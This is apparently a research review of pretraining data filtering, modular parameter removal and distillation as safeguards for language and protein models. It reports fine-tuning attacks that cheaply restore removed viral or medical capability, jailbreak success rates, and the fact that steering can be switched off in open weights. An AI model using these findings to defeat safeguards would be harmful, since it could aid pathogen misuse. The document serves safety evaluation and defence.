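The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned from a corpus with most of the medicine removed, not how much more compute an attack would take. An attacker can start from the finished model, which already knows grammar and a good deal of biology, and train it only on medical text. That is how Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model could catch up after training on only about 100,000 tokens.

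### Recovery by fine-tuning

Rathi and Radford measured the cost of an attack separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until its loss matched that of the unfiltered model. They chose the learning rate that got there fastest. For comparison, they applied Representation Misdirection for Unlearning to an unfiltered model. These were the results at 1.8 billion parameters:

| Safeguard | Tokens needed to recover, relative to unlearning |
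|---|---|
| Unlearning | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

The unlearned model thus needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the model trained with token removal. Before the attack, it had looked like the safest of all the models, with a medical loss three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

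Document filtering did only slightly better than unlearning here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger gap in their biology experiment. The reason is unclear because the experiments differed in many ways, including the subject, the filter and the kind of unlearning.

The table also shows that the slowdown poorly predicts how much training an attacker needs to recover the capability. Token removal caused a slowdown more than 200 times as large as document filtering did, but recovery took only about nine times as many tokens. Recovery can take thirteen times as much training under one safeguard as under another and still take very little. As models grew, recovery took a smaller share of the original training compute for every safeguard. That share fell fastest for unlearning, so filtering's relative advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford did not test an attacker who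 rescales the weights first, but Rosati and colleagues later did.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford examined whether filtering makes a model harder to control. They trained their largest models to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The loss-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. It told the two apart somewhat better when the researchers taught the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence.

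The researchers think the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The success of token removal fits this view, which would also explain a weakness they found in smaller models. Token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore have trouble getting a model to discuss one part of a filtered subject and refuse another.

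The results show that a developer can still teach a filtered model when to refuse. None of the test questions were designed to trick the models, so the tests didn't measure whether those refusals would survive a jailbreak.

### When the labels are wrong

Medicine is an easy subject to label because current language models know a great deal about it. To test the effect of worse labels, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their best classifier's decisions. This classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but once there were many errors, adding more made little difference.

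A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, which removes more harmless text. In models with up to 521 million parameters, this gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as the models grew, because the larger models could learn the retained subjects from the remaining text. But the most aggressive filters also made models worse at everything. A developer would have to train a larger model to make up for that, and the experiments were too limited to show how much larger.

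The classifier can learn from rough labels. The researchers gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens, and the models trained on the filtered data were only slightly worse too, though the gap grew with model size. In another test, a weak classifier labelled the training data for a stronger one. The stronger classifier ended up more accurate than the weak one when it classified tokens, but less accurate when it classified documents.

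These results are encouraging for a developer who has few expert labels. But random errors do less harm than the errors real classifiers make. A classifier that has never seen a particular kind of dangerous text may miss every example of it, and the model could then learn that part of the subject thoroughly.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Another way to handle missed examples is to control where in the model learning happens. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) added neurons to a small language model and trained mainly those neurons on text from the forget domain. They then deleted the neurons and briefly trained the rest of the model to repair the damage.

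This can work even when some of the text to be forgotten is unlabeled. In one experiment, researchers confined what a model learned from the word "California" to a single number in its internal state. Afterwards, that number was also linked to related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied the method only to "California". They call this absorption. Once one part of a model predicts a subject well, it reduces the errors on related text, so training teaches the other parts less about that subject.

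The researchers then removed stories about trees and forests from a 28-million-parameter model. When some of those stories were unlabeled, their method suppressed the subject better than filtering did. But performance on other stories fell in proportion to the amount of text routed to the extra neurons.

The side effects were larger in a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the neurons meant for virology at first raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 increase on biology text related to weapons. A short repair, followed by training on two examples of the biology text, reduced the increases to 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on the biology text.

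In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that does less damage. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and let articles labelled as biology update only a small reserved part of each layer. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model would learn to work without them. After training, they set those parts to zero.

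At any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. However, it needed more compute, since an ordinary model could have reached the same general loss with about 5% less training (the paper also gives a figure of 6%). Filtering the data required no extra compute and slightly improved general knowledge, because the training that would have gone to biology went to other subjects.

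Shilov and colleagues also measured how much a model retained from unlabelled text in the forget domain. They trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, treated Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the parts of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. With filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens in full. The leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all are tiny by current standards.

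Under adversarial fine-tuning, the Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover. A model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed just as many, one filtered for biology alone needed 85 million, and one that had undergone unlearning needed 13 million. The original corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the Wikipedia model needed about two thirds as much to relearn it. This is far more reassuring than Glarou and Jaggi's 100,000 tokens, and the difference shows how strongly such figures depend on the model, the text and the attacker's settings.

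Roland and colleagues used several removable modules so that one model could serve users with different permissions. Their 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer could switch on virology for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Filtering would have required five training runs to do the same, one for each subject and one with none of the four.

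With complete labels, the modular model closely matched the filtered models on both removed and retained subjects. When half of the labels were missing, it removed subjects better than filtering did. Its loss on those subjects equalled that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the loss with filtering equalled that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through.

Even 60% is a slowdown of less than twofold, far below 7,000-fold. Missing labels explain only part of this difference, since filtering a fully labelled topic out of children's stories also gave a figure of about 65%. A more likely reason is that each of the four subjects made up only about 0.25% of the text, so the ordinary model had little specialised knowledge to lose. Medicine was far more common in Rathi and Radford's corpus. The two teams also calculated the figure differently, but filtering out a dangerous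 subject that is rare on the web might well produce a slowdown closer to Roland and colleagues' than to 7,000-fold.

The modules modestly reduced the abilities the models were meant to keep. In the experiments on children's stories, the modular models were as good at general storytelling as an ordinary model given 88% to 94% of the training. In the one direct comparison with filtering, the filtered model was as good as an ordinary model given 96% of the training.

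Training one filtered model and then adding a small removable adapter for each subject is simpler, and it did nearly as well in most tests. The adapters interfered with one another when several were active, and missing labels hurt this method as much as they hurt filtering. But it may be enough for a developer who has good labels and needs only one restricted subject at a time. Roland and colleagues did not test whether later training, such as refusal training, would weaken the separation between modules.

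### Distilling an unlearned model

All these methods require a developer to plan ahead. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to remove an unwanted subject from a model that has already learned it. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce another model's probabilities for the next token. Developers often use it to make a smaller, cheaper copy.

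The researchers first showed that a model can behave as if it lacks a capability while still having it. They took a model that knew English and Korean and trained it to imitate one that had never seen Korean, until their outputs were almost identical. When they then fine-tuned both on Korean, the imitator learned it much faster, so the training had hidden its Korean without removing it. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the one that had never seen Korean, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated.

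In practice, a developer has no such ideal model for a student to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. This teacher behaves as if it lacks the capability. A student that starts from random weights copies that behaviour without the teacher's hidden knowledge. These students resisted fine-tuning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

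Starting from random weights means training a whole new model. To save compute, the researchers also tried shrinking the unlearned model's weights, mixing in random noise, and then repairing the damage by distillation. More damage removed more of the hidden knowledge but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, since the repair could use unlabelled text.

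The saving applies only to a developer who already has a trained model. A developer without one would have to pay for the original training too, making the total cost higher than for filtering. The best results also came from small models and artificial tasks, such as keeping a model's ability to add while removing its ability to multiply.

On Gemma 2 2B, an existing Google model with about two billion parameters, the method made biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore but lowered the score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, by 4.88%. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original corpus. A longer repair might recover more general ability, but it would require more computation unless the developer already planned to distil the model for other reasons.

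## Protein models trained without viral sequences

Some biological AI models learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of human language. Developers usually release these models with open weights and have sometimes cited data filtering to justify this, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Filtering these sequences is easier than filtering prose because public databases record which organism each one came from, but anyone can download the removed sequences from the same databases.

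### What the models predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so a database can store a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. Meta trained ESM-2, a family of protein language models, to predict hidden amino acids in these strings from the letters on both sides.

The estimates are useful because changes that break an important protein rarely survive evolution, so they seldom appear in the databases and the model learns to give them a low probability. To predict a mutation's effect, researchers hide the position and compare the probabilities the model gives to the mutant and original amino acids. If the model gives the original 40% and the mutant 4%, the score is ln(0.04/0.40), or about −2.3, which suggests that the mutation is harmful to the protein. These predictions help researchers design drugs and vaccines, but they might also help somebody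 modify a pathogen.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes two models whose developers removed viral data for this reason. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded sequences unique to viruses, along with viral and non-viral sequences from an official list of dangerous agents and toxins. The model was still trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Evo 2 is a genomic language model, which predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) but kept those that infect bacteria.

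ESM3-open's developers found that removing viral sequences from the training data made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins. This shows that the filtering was selective, but not how much fine-tuning it would take to restore the lost ability.

### Fine-tuning Evo 2 without a twin

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. They fine-tuned a control copy on viruses that infect bacteria, to see how much further training on any viruses would help.

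The first measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses left out of the fine-tuning, the original model had a median perplexity of 3.83, hardly better than guessing. The control reached 3.73 and the model fine-tuned on human viruses 3.55, but the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

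The researchers then tested whether the models could pick out mutations with a particular effect in a virus that was in none of their training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original model and the control did no better than chance. The model fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

Fine-tuning therefore restored some capability, but Black and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the filter's effect fine-tuning had undone. It undid nearly all of the effect if an unfiltered version would have scored 0.60, but only about a third if that version would have scored 0.75.

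In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 until it predicted the effects of viral mutations almost as well as ESM-2, whose training data had not been filtered to remove viral sequences. But ESM-2 is a different kind of model and relatively weak on viral proteins, so nearly matching it does not prove that Evo 2 recovered all the capability it lost to filtering.

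### Unfiltered twins at five sizes

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* provided the missing comparison in October 2026. Aaron Maiwald, who had also worked with Black on the Evo 2 study, wrote it with colleagues at AISI, the University of Oxford and other organisations. They trained ESM-2 models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 315 billion tokens (a token here is essentially one amino acid).

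The complete data contained nearly 50 million proteins, each representing a cluster of similar ones. The researchers made four filters, each of which removed everything that the narrower ones did:

| What the filter removed | Proteins removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Viruses that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
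| All viruses and similar non-viral proteins | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The broadest filter removed 1.9 million proteins from other organisms because they resembled viral ones and might have taught the model about viruses indirectly. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers trained models only with no filter or with one of the two broadest filters.

They tested the models on three tasks:

- **Language modelling:** filling gaps in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins left out of the training data.
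- **Mutation effects:** ranking mutations by how well the protein should still work. The researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.
- **Contacts:** predicting which amino acids touch when the protein folds, although they are far apart in the chain. A simple classifier made these predictions from the model's internal attention weights.

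### What the filtered models lost

Filtering hardly changed performance on non-viral proteins. At every size, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 nats (natural-log units) of that of the unfiltered model of the same size. A rise of 0.008 nats means that the probability of the correct amino acid typically falls by about 0.8%. Mutation-effect correlations changed by less than 0.009.

On viral proteins, the damage was much larger and grew with the size of the model. These are the results for the filter that removed all viruses:

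| Parameters | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Change in viral mutation-effect correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

At 3 billion parameters, excluding viral sequences from training typically lowered the probability the model assigned to the correct amino acid in a viral protein by about 16%. Contact prediction on viral proteins also got worse, by 2.8 percentage points. The changes in mutation-effect correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models.

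The gap grows with model size because the unfiltered model improves faster on viral proteins. The smallest unfiltered model has learned so little about them that filtering barely reduces its performance. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation for viral mutation effects rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model and 0.071 in the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, both models' correlations rose by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford's medical filters also had a larger effect on larger models.

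The gap also grew during training. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the viral loss by 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps and by 0.147 after 150,000, when training ended. Meta trained the original ESM-2 for 500,000 steps, so a commercial developer who trained longer might see a larger effect.

The filtered models still learned something about viral proteins from other proteins. At the two largest model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how they affect its function, possibly because all proteins fold according to the same physics, while a viral protein's function may have no equivalent in other proteins. However, only six of the viral experiments measured stability.

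### One family of viruses

The effect was uneven across viral families, which averages over all viral proteins don't show. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss on viral proteins (counting only families with at least 20 test proteins). Retroviruses were also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, so these predictions had the most room to get worse.

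Retroviruses also dominated the mutation results, accounting for a little over half of the total fall in performance across all 31 viral experiments. The average fall was 0.342 in the six retrovirus experiments and about 0.07 in the other 25. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that performance had fallen at all.

The filter had less effect on the viruses that most worry biosecurity experts. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses raised the loss by 0.361 nats on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. For listed pathogens other than influenza A, which the researchers tested separately, the rise was 0.070 nats. Much of this difference comes from the unfiltered model's good performance on retroviruses. The large average effect is therefore little evidence of protection against the most dangerous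 viruses, because a filter cannot remove a capability that the model would not have acquired even without it.

Broader filters had a larger effect, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the one limited to viruses that infect humans, and raised the viral loss about 1.6 times as much (0.161 nats against 0.102). The two narrower filters mostly affected the families they removed. That suits a developer who wants to preserve capability on other viruses, but removing a few families therefore gives little protection against the rest.

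### Costs that the averages may miss

The results on non-viral proteins are among the clearest evidence that a filter can be selective. But the researchers published one average for all non-viral proteins, which could hide worse performance on some of them, just as the language models' MMLU scores could hide gaps in some subjects. The broadest filter removed about 4% of non-viral proteins, and if the loss rose by 0.1 nats on those alone, the average would rise by only 0.004 nats.

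The two largest models trained without viral sequences even predicted contacts in non-viral proteins slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so this small gain may be due to chance, though it was consistent across the proteins they tested.

The more obvious harm is to scientists who study viruses. Black and colleagues point out that weakening a model's knowledge of viruses may hold back vaccine design, where speed matters during an epidemic, and that functional viral genomes could be useful in gene therapy. These scientists need the same knowledge the filter is meant to remove, so a more precise filter would not help them.

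### Recovery for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues measured tamper resistance by fine-tuning the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed from the pretraining data. They counted a model as recovered when its average score matched that of its unfiltered counterpart. Each fine-tuning run used up to 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the number used in pretraining.

The researchers measured the compute and converted it to dollars at $4 per hour for a high-end graphics processor. The table applies the same conversion at every size. The language-modelling costs are for the models with the broadest filter, tested on viruses that infect bacteria and on unclassified viruses.

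| Parameters | Cost to recover language modelling | Cost to recover mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals. Even the highest is tiny compared with the cost of pretraining. Training the 3-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about $19,000 at the same prices, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

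Performance recovered sooner on some kinds of protein than on others. The 650-million-parameter model caught up on proteins from viruses that infect humans by the first test, for less than $2, so the $80 figure probably overstates the cost for someone interested only in those viruses. Cheaper attacks may also exist, since the researchers tried only ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model.

The attack, which fine-tuned the model on viral sequences, made it slightly worse at modeling non-viral ones. At 650 million parameters, it raised the non-viral loss by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, more than filtering had raised it. That would hardly matter to an attacker interested only in viruses.

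Matching averages might hide gaps on particular proteins, so the researchers checked 45 sets of viral laboratory measurements individually. By the end of fine-tuning, each recovered model scored more than 0.05 below its unfiltered counterpart on at most two sets, although the largest gap was 0.136. The researchers also trained the recovered and unfiltered 3-billion-parameter models on laboratory measurements of mutations, as a scientist might, and the two then scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

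The filtered model also regained some of its lost performance when the researchers trained it on measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its viral mutation-effect correlation rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model as it was before the same training. On a separate set of viral tests, the training closed only 33% of that gap. The unfiltered model improved with this training too, so the filtered one stayed behind. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning on Wikipedia restored none of the filtered language models' lost biology knowledge.

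### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

Larger protein models take more compute to restore, partly because each token takes more compute. Findings differ on whether the share of pretraining needed for recovery also rises with model size. Rathi and Radford found that it fell as their language models grew. Maiwald and colleagues found that it rose, because although their larger models improved more per fine-tuning step, as they had expected, the gap to close grew even faster.

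The two teams pretrained their models on different numbers of tokens, which could by itself explain the disagreement. Suppose recovery takes 1 million tokens for a small model and 4 million for a large one. If both were pretrained on 1 billion tokens, recovery takes 0.1% as many tokens as pretraining for the small model and 0.4% for the large one. If the large model was pretrained on 10 billion instead, its figure drops to 0.04%, although its recovery still takes four times as many tokens as the small model's.

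Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so their largest model saw roughly 30 times as much as their smallest. The number of tokens needed for recovery could therefore have grown more than twentyfold in their experiment and still have fallen as a share of the training text.

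Other differences may have contributed:

- **Architecture:** ESM-2 fills gaps, while Rathi and Radford's models predict the next token.
- **Data:** Viral proteins made up less than 1% of the protein data, whereas medicine was common in the educational web pages. Proteins from different virus families may also have less in common than medical articles do.
- **The attack:** Rathi and Radford chose the fastest learning rate for each model. Maiwald and colleagues used the same one at every size, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

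The protein evidence is also weaker for the largest models than the compute figures suggest. The figures for language modelling imply that the 650-million-parameter model recovered after 3,500 to 4,000 steps and the 3-billion-parameter model after 3,000 to 5,000. These ranges overlap, so the larger model may not have needed more tokens to recover on language modelling, although it did need more on mutation effects. Training protein models on data proportional to their size would show whether the token budget explains the disagreement.

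Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the rising cost could become a substantial obstacle to restoring much larger models. But if the cost rose only in proportion to the number of parameters, restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost about $1,600 to $2,600. The cost would have to rise much faster to stop a well-funded group.

### Removed data that anyone can download

The recovery costs don't include finding suitable data, which may be the largest expense for language models but is a much smaller one for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues took all their sequences from public databases, which already label them by organism, so a developer who discloses which viruses a filter excluded also shows an attacker which sequences to download.

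Compute is no more of an obstacle than it is for a filtered language model, since the cost is close to the $50 estimated there. The remaining barrier is skill, and fine-tuning is routine in this field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* counted 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found that developers had fine-tuned 253 of them from an existing model, most often from the ESM-2 family. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them when the data is public.

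An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model, because the original, unfiltered ESM-2 is available. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models predict viral proteins, but no benchmark yet relates a change in those scores to a change in the risk of harm, so nobody knows how much practical danger a filter removes.

Restricting access to the data could make filtering more durable. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for governing some biological data the way institutions govern sensitive health records. They want to restrict only the small share of data that materially increases the potential for misuse and keep the rest open.

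The protein experiment gives this proposal some support. The models generally needed data from a virus family to predict its proteins well, and filtering out some families did little harm to predictions for the others. Controlling a small amount of data might therefore protect against misuse of those families without much hindering other research. Such controls would work best for unpublished sequences, since people can keep using copies of those already in public databases.

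## Experiments that filter toxic text and harmful behaviour

The biology, medicine and protein experiments removed knowledge. Developers also filter out insults, hate speech and other toxic text, hoping to change how a model behaves. These filters make a model less likely to produce toxic text on its own. But in several experiments, models trained on more harmful text responded better to later safety measures. Some researchers therefore now keep such text, rewrite it or add more.

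### Less toxic output, weaker recognition

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters each to measure how choices about training data affect the models. For the toxicity experiments, they scored documents with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity, and removed those above a chosen score. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

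The researchers measured toxic output by giving the models prompts likely to provoke it. They measured how well the models recognised toxic text by fine-tuning each one on labelled examples of offensive text and testing it on new ones. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions on many subjects. The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages, as changes from a model trained on the full collection.

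| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The strictest filter cut the toxicity score on harmless prompts by about half, from 41.8 to 19.8, so filtering clearly can change a model's propensities. On toxic prompts, the score fell by only about a third, from 84.6 to 55.0. Even a model that has read little toxic text can continue in the style of the prompt.

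Filtering modestly reduced the models' ability to recognise toxic text, by amounts that varied across tests and corpora. With the strictest filter, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest test, a set of hate speech designed to be difficult to detect, but by less than a percentage point on another test, ToxiGen. On a second corpus, a filter that kept a similar share of the data lowered accuracy on the hardest test by 2.8 points.

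Longpre and colleagues suggest that the question-answering scores may have fallen because the filtered models had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because a filter that removed low-quality pages kept only 73% of C4 yet improved the same scores by 1.2%. Toxic pages evidently contain more useful material for answering questions than low-quality pages do. The researchers advise developers to prioritize the ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and to reduce toxic output afterwards by other means.

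### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested that advice directly. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in five-point steps, with two models trained at each step. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with the largest 4chan share were trained on about a quarter more text in total than the models with none.

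Li and colleagues expected the extra toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activation space, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If the directions for toxicity and a harmless concept overlap by 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless concept. The researchers call a concept's largest overlap with any other concept its entanglement.

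With *N* directions in *M* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more. The researchers trained a toy model with 12 patterns in four dimensions, where this minimum is 0.43. When one pattern was rare in the training data, its direction overlapped more with the others. As they added examples of it, its overlap fell towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text should represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps more with other concepts, making it hard to suppress without side effects.

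The evidence from the larger models supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head, a small component of the model. On average, these classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained on 25% 4chan text than for the model trained on none, a statistically significant difference. The model trained on 4chan text also had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate.

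The researchers then tried four ways to make the models less toxic. They tested a prompt asking for respectful language, and steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on good answers and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

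| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

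Before treatment, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained without 4chan text, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Larger shares made it less effective, though it still worked better than with no 4chan text.

Strong steering exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because it damaged that model's general ability more than the clean model's. The 4chan model's loss on ordinary web text rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model, meaning it typically gave the correct next token about 30% less probability. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under medium steering, where its loss was 2.85, with the clean model under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference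 training gives clearer evidence, because it left the two models with almost the same loss.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The test used only 200 prompts, so this difference could be due to chance. The 4chan model may also have complied less partly because steering had made it worse at writing.

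Anyone who downloads the weights can turn off the steering, which leaves a model more toxic than the clean one.

Loss masking may avoid this drawback, because the model reads toxic words but is not trained to produce them. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* describes a test on a billion-parameter model near the end of its pretraining. The researchers added 212 million tokens from Reddit threads that contained toxic comments, about 5% of the text in that stage. With masking, the model's internal activity separated toxic from harmless comments better than after ordinary training on the same threads, and its output did not become more toxic. Training only on the harmless sentences from those threads did not improve recognition, so the toxic sentences seem to have been necessary.

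### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, looked at a different propensity, the tendency to comply with harmful requests. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of it. In the first version they kept only text with a score of 0. They then added back the rest in altered forms:

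- **Rewritten text:** a language model rewrote documents with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks. A page about a postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- **Refusals:** documents with scores of 4 or 5 became conversations in which somebody makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and explains why.
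- **Moral lessons:** the refusals became articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Harm tags:** a special marker appeared at random places in harmful text, so the model learned to expect it there. When the model writes, a search program compares several possible continuations and discards the half in which the marker is most likely to come next.

All the models then had the same kind of safety training, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, as a customer with no harmful intent might. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning, and the average score on nine general benchmarks.

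| Pretraining data | Attack success | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safe text only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus harm tags and search | 8.4% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The much larger fall in successful attacks after they added the altered text is strong evidence for this, unlike the five-point gap between two single models. Timing also mattered, since about 30% of attacks succeeded when they introduced the tags only during the later safety training.

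The final figure of 8.4% depends on the search program, which anyone running an open-weight model can leave out, so the 20.0% figure is more relevant to these models. However, the 20.0% figure comes from fine-tuning on mathematics, not from an attempt to remove the safeguards.

The general benchmarks show little overall loss of capability. The model trained only on safe text scored just 0.1 points below the unfiltered one, although Maini and colleagues warn that such training risks a significant loss of factual knowledge. With the refusals and moral lessons added, the score on mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7% and on trivia questions from 35.2% to 33.3%. All the models scored 27% to 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so that test could hardly have revealed any loss.

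Several of the same researchers returned to the subject in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained four models of the same size. One was trained only on safe text, and the other three were given a mixture that included the rewritten text and refusals, starting at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. Before any safety training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four with ordinary text generation. It also answered 6.0% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 12.7% for the model given the mixture from the beginning, although their averages over seven benchmarks differed by 1.1 points.

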